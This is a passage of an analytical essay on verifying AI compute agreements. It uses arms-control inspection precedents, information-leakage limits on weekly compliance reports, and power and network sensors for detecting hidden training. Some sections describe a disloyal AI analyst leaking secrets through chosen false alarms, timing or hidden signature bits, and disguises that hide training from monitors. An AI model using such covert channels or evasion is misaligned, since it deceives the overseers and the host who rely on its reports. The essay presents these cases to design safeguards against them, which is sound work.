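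Blinded mode is the closest thing in regular use to a warhead information barrier. One advantage is that its reference library is not secret, so a company can install the software and database on its own machine and run the test before the inspectors arrive. This reassures an honest host that the display will not reveal its recipes, but a dishonest host could use the same test to check whether its chemical would pass.

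The method cannot report a chemical that is missing from the library. OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008), which covers the first 13 sampling inspections, describes a plant where the database lacked three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that the owner had declared. A search for matches would have missed them. By 2016 the database held mass spectra for 4,022 chemicals. Forman and Gregg's *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (2014) estimates that the number of registered chemical substances was growing by about 15,000 a day. In OPCW's *Verification* (2015), the organisation's scientific advisers noted that the database lacked some incapacitating agents that are not on the treaty's lists, and that inspectors had no proven method for the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, which are on the lists.

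False matches are the opposite problem. By February 2016 inspectors had completed 82 sampling inspections at Schedule 2 plants. According to OPCW's *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016), matches with undeclared chemicals were routine. Some came from impurities in amounts too small to declare, and others from harmless compounds that resembled a listed one closely enough to meet the criteria for a match. The inspectors resolved the false matches by studying the rest of the data, which blinded mode hides.

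At first, a team that needed to investigate further had to reinstall the computer's hard drive and analyse the sample again. OPCW's *New Features in Sampling and Analysis During Schedule 2 Inspections* (2009) introduced a more flexible version, in which the chemist can, if the host agrees, consult a commercial library about a compound that has produced a match, while the rest of the protection stays in place. Even so, the OPCW Laboratory's *Sampling and Analysis* warns that the restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully identifying what a sample contains.

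Hosts allowed open mode in 11 of the first 13 inspections and insisted on the protection of blinded mode in only two. The OPCW took this as a sign of trust in its procedures. An honest company also has a self-interested reason to prefer open mode, because an unexplained match could harm it more than letting an inspector see its solvents.

These inspections found no undeclared listed chemicals, but they would not have been very hard for a determined cheat to evade. Hosts had five days' notice, and plant staff usually drew the samples, which typically numbered one to three. During the trial period the inspectors also promised not to sample outside the declared part of the plant. The record shows that a filtered instrument is practical in a working factory, but it provides much less evidence about whether one would catch a government that had prepared for it.

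### Cameras and instruments that run without inspectors

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they leave equipment behind, including more than 1,300 surveillance cameras that the agency maintained in 2021. The cameras help preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or misused material or equipment since inspectors last counted it. If the record is broken, inspectors may have to count everything again, which is impossible for some items.

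The agency seals the equipment so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened it. Its cameras digitally sign images so that later alterations can be detected, and encrypt them so that outsiders cannot view them. Rauf (2020) describes electronic seals in Iran that reported their status to inspectors, and instruments whose readings the agency collected automatically.

IAEA staff see everything the cameras record. A host protects its secrets by negotiating where the cameras point, and then relies on the agency to keep the images confidential.

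The *on-line enrichment monitor* reveals far less. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a little of the uranium-235 that reactors and bombs use. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The monitor sits on a pipe carrying the gas, and *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* explains how it works. A detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, while other sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas. The count shows how much uranium-235 is in the pipe, and the pressure and temperature show how much gas there is in total. In simplified form,

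enrichment ∝ *C* × *T* / *P*,

where *C* is the rate of gamma rays, *T* the absolute temperature and *P* the pressure. If the gas starts at 3.67% uranium-235 and *C* rises by half while *T* and *P* stay the same, the enrichment has risen to about 5.5%.

The example resembles the monitor's first real task. Under the 2015 nuclear deal (JCPOA), Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67%, and the IAEA installed the monitor there in January 2016. Inspectors had previously sent samples to the agency's laboratories, which took three weeks or longer, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. The IAEA sealed all the monitor's components, including its computer. The device can sit outside the halls that hold the centrifuges, so it can check enrichment without revealing how the centrifuges work. The IAEA continued to take some samples for laboratory analysis because it was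 more precise.

The monitor is laid out much like the system proposed for the computing hall, but it does not need an AI analyst because checking compliance takes only a one-line physics calculation.

### The recordings that Iran kept

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures it had accepted under the deal. IAEA (2022) describes a temporary understanding under which the cameras and other monitoring equipment kept running and the agency kept servicing them, while the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime.

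The first serious loss came within months. On 23 June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran took down the cameras and did not let inspectors examine them until September. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the inspectors found one camera destroyed and another badly damaged, and that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge for the activities those cameras had recorded. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, in Arms Control Today, reports that he doubted the storage unit had simply vanished.

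Iran agreed in September 2021 to let inspectors service the remaining cameras, but Grossi was already telling governments that the agency's confidence had fallen sharply, according to UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021). Iran was also bargaining with the recordings. Crisis Group, which analyses conflicts, quoted Iran's envoy as saying that the agency would not get the memory cards until Iran resumed its commitments under the nuclear deal. Without them, the agency could not confirm whether a new workshop at Esfahan had started production. In April 2022 the agency installed cameras at another workshop, in Natanz, but Iran would withhold those recordings too, according to Gambrell's *UN Watchdog Installs New Cameras At Iran Centrifuge Workshop* (2022).

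In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of much of the monitoring equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reported that the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flowmeter would also be removed, though about forty cameras would remain elsewhere. At several sites inspectors took down the cameras and stored them there, with the recordings, under IAEA seals. The IAEA warned of a permanent loss of information. Even if Iran fully returned to the deal, the agency could no longer be sure that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water it had produced since February 2021. Finished centrifuges can be moved, and a later visit to the workshop won't show how many it made.

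After Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, Iran announced that it was ending cooperation with the agency. It removed cameras and other monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech.

Seals and digital signatures can show that a recording is genuine, but they cannot make a host hand it over. The server in the computing hall would have the same weakness, because a host unable to forge its reports could still disconnect it. A weekly report would at least expose a refusal within days, whereas under the arrangement with Iran, evidence accumulated for almost sixteen months without inspectors having access to it.

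Deleting the raw data each week would protect the host, but it would also destroy the kind of record the IAEA had hoped to recover from Iran, which could be used to fill a gap later. The parties could instead keep an encrypted copy in a third country and leave the key with the host. The host could then refuse to decrypt the record but could not destroy it. The host would also have to trust the encryption for as long as its secrets mattered.

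### Machine learning in the review of footage

More than a thousand cameras produce far more footage than inspectors can comfortably watch, and most of it shows nothing of interest. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) identified two promising uses of AI at the IAEA, reviewing video and checking spent reactor fuel. Accuracy and false alarms were problems for both. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that IAEA staff designed to follow spent fuel through surveillance images and reduce the hours inspectors spend on review.

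The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, an account of a January 2025 meeting in Vienna, lists the review of surveillance footage among the tasks in which AI was already saving the agency resources. Euratom, which runs a separate inspection system for the European Union, has a new tool that reduces the number of events people must review by 98%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

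The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, also says that the tool still catches everything that matters. This is harder to establish than the time saving, because real diversions of nuclear material are so rare that there are few examples to test it on.

These systems sort images that the inspectorate already holds, and people can review the footage if a result looks odd. They are a precedent for automating the tedious part of verification. They don't protect the host's secrets, and nobody has yet used them to reach a conclusion that people can't check against the images.

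### Overflights, factory gates and test sites

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It protects the observed state mainly by capping the quality of the sensors. The ground resolution of photographs is limited to 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck. Infrared and radar images must be coarser. Members certify each aircraft and its sensors in advance, the observed state can inspect them before a flight, and its representatives travel on board. Both states receive the images, and any other member can buy a copy.

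Sharing the images prevented anyone from exaggerating or hiding what a flight had recorded, but it did not prevent the treaty's decline. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. The United States cited those restrictions when it left in 2020, and also accused Russia of using the images to choose targets. Russia left the following year. The American accusation shows that a state may come to resent disclosure even when it helped set the limits.

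The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a different boundary, the factory gate. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union assembled at Votkinsk and whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This *portal monitoring* gave neither side a right to tour the other's factory. At Votkinsk the Americans could also X-ray a missile inside its closed canister.

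In March 1990, a dispute over how the scanner should operate became a crisis when Soviet officials sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. Scanning went ahead after the two governments negotiated, and monitoring at the gates continued until 2001, as the treaty had planned. Baker thinks that accepting inspections of intermediate-range missiles first helped prepare the superpowers for inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more.

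The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies mainly on a network of about 300 sensor stations, but it would also permit inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres after a suspicious event. Its managed-access rules let a host cover equipment and close off small areas. The host can also limit radiation measurements to checking whether the types and energies relevant to a nuclear explosion are present, much as the OPCW's blinded mode limits chemical analysis. The treaty has not entered into force, so inspectors have tried these rules only in exercises.

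### Which limits lasted

The systems with the clearest operating records divide the work in quite different ways:

| System | What it senses | Where analysis takes place | What leaves the site | Who holds the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded chemical sampling | Compounds in a few samples | In the inspectors' instrument, on site | Matches with the OPCW database | The instrument's computer; host and inspectors divide the samples |
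| IAEA cameras | Activity within an agreed view | At the IAEA | The images | The IAEA, but Iran held its recordings from 2021, under seal |
| Enrichment monitor | Gamma rays, pressure and temperature | In a sealed computer, on site | Enrichment readings | Sealed IAEA equipment |
| Open Skies flights | Images of limited sharpness | In each country | All the images | Both states, with copies for other members |

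Limits on the instruments have proved fairly durable. The OPCW made its blinded mode more flexible without abandoning it, and the cap on Open Skies photographs was still in place when the two largest members left. Arrangements that required a host to keep handing things over or letting people in were much more fragile. Iran could have the enrichment monitor removed, so it did not need to defeat the monitor's seals.

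Votkinsk is the encouraging exception, and reciprocity probably helped. The Soviet Union had inspectors at an American factory and would have risked losing that access if it had permanently blocked the scanner. Iran had no inspectors abroad to lose, and American sanctions had already taken away much of what it gained from the deal. Two states that each placed a secure server in the other's computing halls would be closer to the Votkinsk case, since either could respond to a missing weekly report by withholding its own.

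## What a high-level conclusion can reveal

Before agreeing to send a weekly report from the computing hall, the host would want to know what it could reveal. Proposals tend to rely on keeping the report brief. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, suggest that a trusted data centre could repeat some of the host's work and release only "the concise answer to governance-related questions". They also think the underlying data could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Brevity by itself offers little protection, because even a one-sentence report could reveal that the hall is simulating a new warhead.

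A stricter definition of a *high-level* report requires that the parties list every permitted message in advance, that each message answer only the compliance question, and that the message's form and timing depend on nothing in the hall except that answer. *Consistent*, *not consistent* and *cannot tell* satisfy the conditions on content, but the condition on form and timing is harder to meet.

### How much leaves, how much it tells and what it is worth

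A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A report chosen from *N* permitted messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If each report must be one of three words, it carries at most about 1.58 bits, and a year of weekly reports carries at most about 82. This limit holds even if the AI analyst secretly works for the inspecting party and picks its words to pass on secrets. A year of reports could still reveal a location, since about 42 bits can identify one ten-metre square anywhere on Earth.

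A paragraph of free text can carry much more information. With 600 characters, each a letter or a space, it can carry up to 600 × log₂ 27, or about 2,850 bits, which is enough for eleven 256-bit encryption keys. Most such paragraphs would be gibberish, but one that reads naturally and has 50 places where either of two words would fit can still hide 50 bits in those word choices alone.

An honest analyst would use far less than the full capacity, because its reports would be predictable. Suppose the inspecting party expects "consistent" with a probability of 98% and each of the other answers with a probability of 1%. The average information in a report is then

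*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* = (0.98 × 0.029) + (2 × 0.01 × 6.64) ≈ 0.16 bits,

or 8.4 bits a year. The true figure would be lower still, because the hall's running total links each week's answer to the last.

The average hides a large difference between the words, since "consistent" carries only 0.03 bits here and "not consistent" carries 6.64. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the related objection that an average suits a channel used many times, but not an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs. Researchers therefore also ask how much a report raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret on the first try. A report limited to three words can at most triple that chance, because the observer can prepare a different guess for each word, but none of those guesses was more likely to be right beforehand than the observer's original best guess. Over a year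 the limit is a factor of 3⁵², or about 6 × 10²⁴. This limit is far too low for the observer to find a random 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, but more than high enough to allow the observer to identify which of 1,000 research projects is using the hall.

The value of a leak depends on what the adversary needs, as well as on how many bits it reveals. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that holds a ten-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals one of the passwords at random. By the usual measure, this leaks ten bits whatever the adversary needs. But an adversary who needs the whole list gains almost nothing, since the chance of guessing it rises only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. An adversary who needs to get into any one account benefits far more, because the chance of success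 rises from about one in a thousand to certainty.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (2012), an earlier paper from the same group, addressed this by adding a *gain function*, which specifies how much each possible guess would be worth to the adversary. The function can assign value to guessing part of a secret, or something close to it. A year of temperature readings from the hall might fill a large file but be worth almost nothing to a rival, while one bit about whether work on a new warhead had begun could change the rival's defence plans.

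The limit on guessing also applies to the value of a guess. Receiving one of three permitted words can at most triple the expected value of the observer's best guess, whatever the observer already knows, provided that no guess has a negative value. This guarantee is weak when the observer has already narrowed down the possibilities. If a rival thinks three explanations of the hall's activity are equally likely, a single word could reveal which is right.

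### Repeated questions and outside intelligence

A fixed question about the limit of 10²⁶ operations will produce much the same answer every week. The inspecting party would learn far more if it could choose each question based on the previous answers. By setting each new threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range, it could find the size of the hall's largest training run to within a millionth of the original range in twenty questions.

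Rowstron notes that an outsider could extract an encryption key in a similar way, by asking about one bit at a time. His cap on the number of questions, or *question budget*, limits this. Each answer is one of four permitted options, so it carries at most two bits, and 40 questions can reveal no more than 80. That leaves 176 bits of a 256-bit key unknown, which is still far too many to guess. But four such sessions could reveal the whole key, so the budget has to cover the life of the agreement. It also has to cover everybody who might share the answers, since ten allied states with 80 bits each would have 800 between them.

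Outside intelligence can affect how much an inspecting state learns from a fixed question, even when the answer carries at most one bit. Suppose infrared satellite images show the hall running at full power for 45 weeks, long enough to exceed the limit. The inspecting state believes only two explanations are possible, one enormous training run or a long campaign of weapons simulations. A report of "consistent" rules out the training run, so the state concludes that the hall was running weapons simulations.

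No useful report is safe against every combination with outside knowledge. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved a similar result for databases, showing that for any useful database, some outside knowledge would make its answers leak a secret. A result by Alvim and colleagues is partly reassuring. The report cannot leak more about any other secret than its capacity allows, however closely that secret is connected to the hall's data.

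The observer's other information may also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a measure of leakage that accounts for inaccurate, misleading or outdated outside information. A rival that combined an accurate report with an inaccurate tip could become confident of something false, which might harm the host as much as a real leak.

### Signals outside the permitted words

The limit of 82 bits a year covers only the choice of word, but the time of arrival can carry information too. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take longer, and Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that an observer can infer the length from the timing. A disloyal analyst could also delay its report on purpose. If the report may arrive in any minute of the week, the choice of minute carries up to 13.3 bits, more than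 eight times as much as the word. The analyst could also send nothing, which effectively gives it a fourth word to choose from.

The digital signature that proves a report is genuine can also leak information, though less obviously. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while studying an arms control plan. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Schmeh (2018), in *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, describes a sealed unit in each silo that would report "missile" or "no missile", along with a code from a Soviet-built module to prove that the report was genuine. Simmons realised that the code could carry a hidden message, and ten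 bits would be enough to identify the silo.

Some of the story is uncertain. One of Schmeh's readers doubted that the treaty limited Minuteman missiles in this way, and Schmeh could not work out exactly how the original attack operated. The United States never used the system, which according to Simmons was too expensive.

The general method is well understood. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considers signature schemes in which the signer picks a random number each time, so that any message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest signer can replace the random number with a secret message. The signature still passes every check, and only somebody who shares the signer's secret key can recover what it hides. By 1998 Simmons thought that popular schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature. For the computing hall, the possible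 channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Most it could carry in a week | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of three words | 1.58 bits | 82 bits |
| One of three words, or silence | 2 bits | 104 bits |
| The minute in which the report arrives | 13.3 bits | 692 bits |
| The random number in the signature | about 200 bits | about 10,400 bits |
| A free-text paragraph of 600 characters | about 2,850 bits | about 148,000 bits |
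| A cable that carries one bit a second | 604,800 bits | about 31 million bits |

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that physical limits are more robust than trust. The table includes the cable for this reason, since its bandwidth limits how much data can leave even if the security software fails. This would help prevent the theft of a large AI model, but even a very slow cable could carry many short secrets.

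The parties could close most of these channels fairly easily. Duddu and He make their model produce a fixed amount of text each time, padding short answers, so that response time no longer depends on the answer's length. Rowstron suggests a constant response time of perhaps 20 minutes, though he did not build it. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, many times longer than his actual audits. Such a delay would not matter for a weekly report. A simple timer outside the server could release the word at noon every Monday, and send "cannot tell" if the server had supplied nothing.

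The parties could choose a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. They could also generate any random numbers jointly, by the digital equivalent of tossing a coin. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway device that includes such coin tosses and is designed to erase timing signals and any messages hidden in the headers of network traffic.

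### The false accusation as a message

*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype AI auditor with a fixed program that can limit its output to a single bit per run. A reader discussing the design pointed out that a disloyal model could still use that bit to report something else.

Suppose the inspecting party has secretly instructed the analyst in the hall to report "not consistent" in the first week of March if the host is working on a new warhead there. The host has not broken the agreement and may eventually clear its name, but by then the inspecting party will have received the message. If honest false alarms occur in 1% of weeks, and the inspecting party had thought the warhead work as likely as not, an alarm that week would make it 99% confident that the work was under way.

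A false alarm would give the host little reason to suspect a plot, because an honest analyst with the same error rate would have a 41% chance of raising at least one in a year. If the host then opened the hall to prove its innocence, it would reveal far more than one bit of information. A disloyal analyst could attract even less attention by falsely reporting "cannot tell", which is not an accusation.

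The reader who raised the problem thought it might be tolerable because only a few bits could leak, and suggested a majority vote among models from different countries as a safeguard. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a company with many moderately valuable secrets, but less reasonable for a government whose most important secret is the answer to one yes-or-no question, since one bit could reveal it.

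### What the remedies cost

A fixed set of answers strictly limits how much information can leak, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. When Rowstron repeated his audits with the wrong papers, some answers about general code quality changed even though the code was the same. These mostly looked like borderline cases, and he advised reading the detailed verdict instead of relying on one word. Free text would show such doubts, but it needs much more checking for protected information. In Duddu and He's design, a second model checks each answer, and a third rewrites it if the second finds protected information. These models can't guarantee a limit on leakage as a list of three permitted words can.

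*Auditor in a box* also describes an intermediate option, in which a company may ask what share of a user's conversations concern work. The system releases only totals, and only for groups of at least three. Totals can still carry more information than a conclusion in words, since a count between 0 and 1,000 can hold almost ten bits. Comparing totals from successive weeks could also reveal a job that started in between.

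Question budgets appear in other settings where outputs can leak secrets. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) lets the owner of an AI model on a small device limit how often anyone can run the model, because enough outputs could help an adversary copy it. With a budget, however, an inspector may run out of questions halfway through a suspicious case. Rowstron's 21 audits, each covering five broad topics, used between 23 and 54 questions, and a cap of 40 per audit would have cut seven of them short. He suggests that the host could also approve each question beforehand, but a host with something to hide would refuse questions that might expose it.

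Delaying a report makes a leak less useful to a rival, although the number of bits leaked stays the same. *Security without Dystopia* proposes holding back tactically useful information while still allowing later scrutiny. A report delayed by six months would not help a rival plan an attack for next week. But in those six months the hall could perform another 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half the limit, before anyone outside learned that it had broken the agreement. Delay also does little against a rival that has kept its old satellite images and can compare them with the report.

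Statistical agencies often protect people by adding random noise to published figures. *Differential privacy* makes that protection exact. Take two sets of data, *D* and *D*′, that differ in only one person's record. A procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

P(output in *S* | *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(output in *S* | *D*′).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any particular person.

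This works well for a survey of many sites. If 100 out of 1,000 sites are breaking a rule, noise with ε = 1 would typically change the published total by only one or two, while making it hard to tell whether a given site is among them. At a single site, however, the fact that the noise protects is the same fact that the inspecting party wants to detect. Applying the definition to the computing hall gives

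P(alarm | violation) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm | compliance).

If a compliant host receives a false alarm in 1% of weeks and ε is 1, the system can raise the alarm in at most 2.7% of the weeks in which the host is cheating.

Allowing more false alarms raises that limit but creates another problem. Suppose the server gives only two answers, and noise makes it give the correct one 75% of the time (an ε of about 1.1). A compliant host would receive about 13 alarms a year and a persistent violator about 39. The inspecting party could eventually tell them apart by counting alarms, but by then the noise would no longer protect the host.

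The host could ask for noise that protects each computing job separately rather than the whole hall. But a forbidden training run might be a single job, and the same limit would then apply to it. A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, which proposes using AI agents as inspectors, adds that a cheat can keep its violations within the normal range of errors and rely on inspectors learning to ignore anomalies after repeated false alarms.

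### When compliance is itself the secret

Some hosts, like Britain between the world wars, want to hide exactly what an agreement requires them to show. A year of "consistent" reports, for instance, would show a rival that the computing hall had not trained an AI model above the limit. A host that obeyed the agreement but wanted others to fear that it had such a model would lose the advantage of that fear.

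Better cryptography does not stop a conclusion from revealing information. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) asks how an AI system could prove a claim based on confidential data, such as medical records, without revealing the data. Formally, the system claims that some hidden evidence would pass an agreed test. Even a perfect proof reveals that the claim is true, and in a facility inspection that is the secret. A report that left the inspecting party undecided would be useless for verification, so the check must be complete (compliant halls usually pass) and sound (violating halls usually fail). If a compliant hall receives "consistent" 99% of the time and a violating hall 1% of the time, one such report will take an evenly undecided party to 99% confidence that the hall is compliant.

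Changing the question can sometimes limit what the answer reveals. In the silo plan, the contents of each silo were secret but the total was not. A system that pooled the data could report only whether the 1,000 silos together held more than 100 missiles. If the answer were "no", a rival would still have, at best, about a one-in-ten chance of finding a missile in any particular silo.

This works because the agreement allows some silos to hold missiles. If the rule were that none of ten computing halls may exceed the limit, a single "consistent" result for the whole group would reveal that every hall had complied. Pooling would hide only which hall broke the rule, and the inspecting party would usually need to know that.

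## Whether the sensors tell the truth and cover everything

The weekly report can be only as accurate as the data that reach the secure server. If the host controlled those data, even a flawless AI analyst would find only what the host wanted it to find.

The data could be false, for example if the host substituted power readings from a quieter week. Data could also be missing because some of the hall's chips had no meter or tap. Or the readings could be true and complete, but the forbidden training run took place in another building that the host never declared. Better sensors in the hall help against false and missing data, but they can't detect anything in the other building.

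### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, separates checks on the computing that a host has declared from checks for computing that it hasn't. This gives four tasks, which would look like this for the hall:

| What the inspecting party must establish | Question about the hall | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations are accurate | Did the job labelled "fluid dynamics" run as described? | Rerunning random parts of it |
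| Declared work obeys the rules | Did any declared training run exceed 10²⁶ operations? | The AI analyst's study of logs and code |
| Known facilities do no undeclared work | Do the declared jobs account for all the hall's computing? | Power meters and network taps |
| No facility is hidden | Does the host have another hall? | Records of where AI chips are |

A host that wants to cheat will target the check that the inspecting party does worst. If three checks would each detect a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only 30% of the time, the system will catch such a host only about 30% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that several small violations of different kinds could together amount to a large one, so each check needs some margin. They limit the framework to cases involving thousands of AI chips running for months, which would include the hall.

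They describe six layers of evidence. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). A fourth relies on security features inside the AI chips, but nobody can add these to existing chips, and the inspecting party may not trust the manufacturer. The last two, network taps and physical sensors such as power meters, are outside the chips. These could be installed in existing halls, but they give only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing.

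### Power meters

The inspecting party could own the power meter and attach it to the supply cables, so that its readings never passed through the host's hardware or software. Every arithmetic operation uses energy, but total energy is only loosely related to total computing because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls.

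Suppose the declared work could have used anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy. The inspecting party then has to accept a reading of 100. If the declared work used only 80, the other 20 units could have powered hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this slack on NVIDIA A100 chips. They calculated the most hidden computing that a power record could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. The fraction can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and in the worst case it was 1.16. That figure combines every assumption that favours the cheat, but even a schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41. With the most additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, the fraction fell to 0.059. If the same fractions applied to the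 hall, hidden work could reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 weeks at 1.16, 101 weeks at 0.41, or 13 years at 0.059.

A power record can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished AI training, *inference* (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised AI training in four ways. After learning from three of the disguises, the classifier usually detected the fourth at least 99% of the time. The hardest disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule designed for it raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed AI training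 by 28% to 69%.

A classifier of this kind looks for known signs of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the inspecting party record a chip's electric current while it does permitted work. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

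The alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work that was missing from the recordings set it off almost continuously, so the inspecting party would have to record the hall's weapons simulations too. The recordings are a reference, like the template in a warhead inspection, and proving that the reference is genuine is a problem in both cases. Recordings that are merely incomplete are easy to spot. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time.

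Contaminated recordings are more dangerous. If the host runs training while the inspecting party is recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The inspecting party has to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with known examples of training. The tests can mislead if these examples are easier to recognise than hidden training would be. Recordings also have to cover several days, since a monitor based on a single session flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

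Using one meter for the whole building would be cheaper. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day's readings still exposed at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

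These results look promising for a rule against large training runs, but the power data came from a model rather than a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm, possibly including weapons simulations, also triggers the method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that, in the longer term, training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

Power readings can also reveal more than the host might expect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the numerical parameters of neural networks. Fast, detailed readings should therefore go only to the secure server. A slow meter for the whole building would reveal less, but it would still show when the hall was busy.

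### Network taps, cameras and enclosures

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, which could include programs, training data, users' requests and the finished AI model, depending on the cable. It would be the most informative sensor in the hall and the most dangerous to the host.

Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, which can carry around a terabyte a second and often use proprietary designs. Taps between servers are more practical, but they miss traffic that stays inside a server. The traffic through one of these taps, at about 100 gigabytes a second, would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the system would have to sample it or reduce it to fingerprints. If the traffic is encrypted, the host must also give the system the keys.

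In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, Cankaya proposes drawing a boundary around a group of chips and tapping every link that crosses it. This suits chips that answer users' requests, because the requests and answers have to cross the boundary. Chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, so the inspecting party would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the fastest links as well.

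Ordinary taps are a mature technology. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. Cankaya knew of no commercial tap that turned traffic into fingerprints at full speed using simple, fixed circuits, although most of the necessary research exists. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is still investigating whether passive taps will work on the fastest links.

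Cameras can show people moving chips or changing cables, much as they help inspectors keep track of nuclear material, but they can't show what a chip is calculating. A *tamper-evident enclosure* is a sealed box that shows damage if someone opens it. It can protect a meter or tap while revealing very little itself, but inspectors have to visit the hall and examine a random sample of the boxes.

Such a box does not prevent tampering, and a skilled enough attacker might leave no trace. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Cankaya doubts that anyone will solve it soon and therefore adds continuous surveillance, inspections and perhaps guards.

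| Sensor | What it can show | Main limit | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on each chip | Likely type of work, and a rough limit on its amount | Needs trustworthy reference data | Details of AI models, work schedule |
| Power meter for the building | Rhythm of a large training run | Other work can look similar | Times of heavy activity |
| Network tap | The data that cross a boundary | Misses activity inside the boundary | Programs, data and models |
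| Camera | Movement of people, chips and cables | Cannot show what chips calculate | Layout, equipment and staff |
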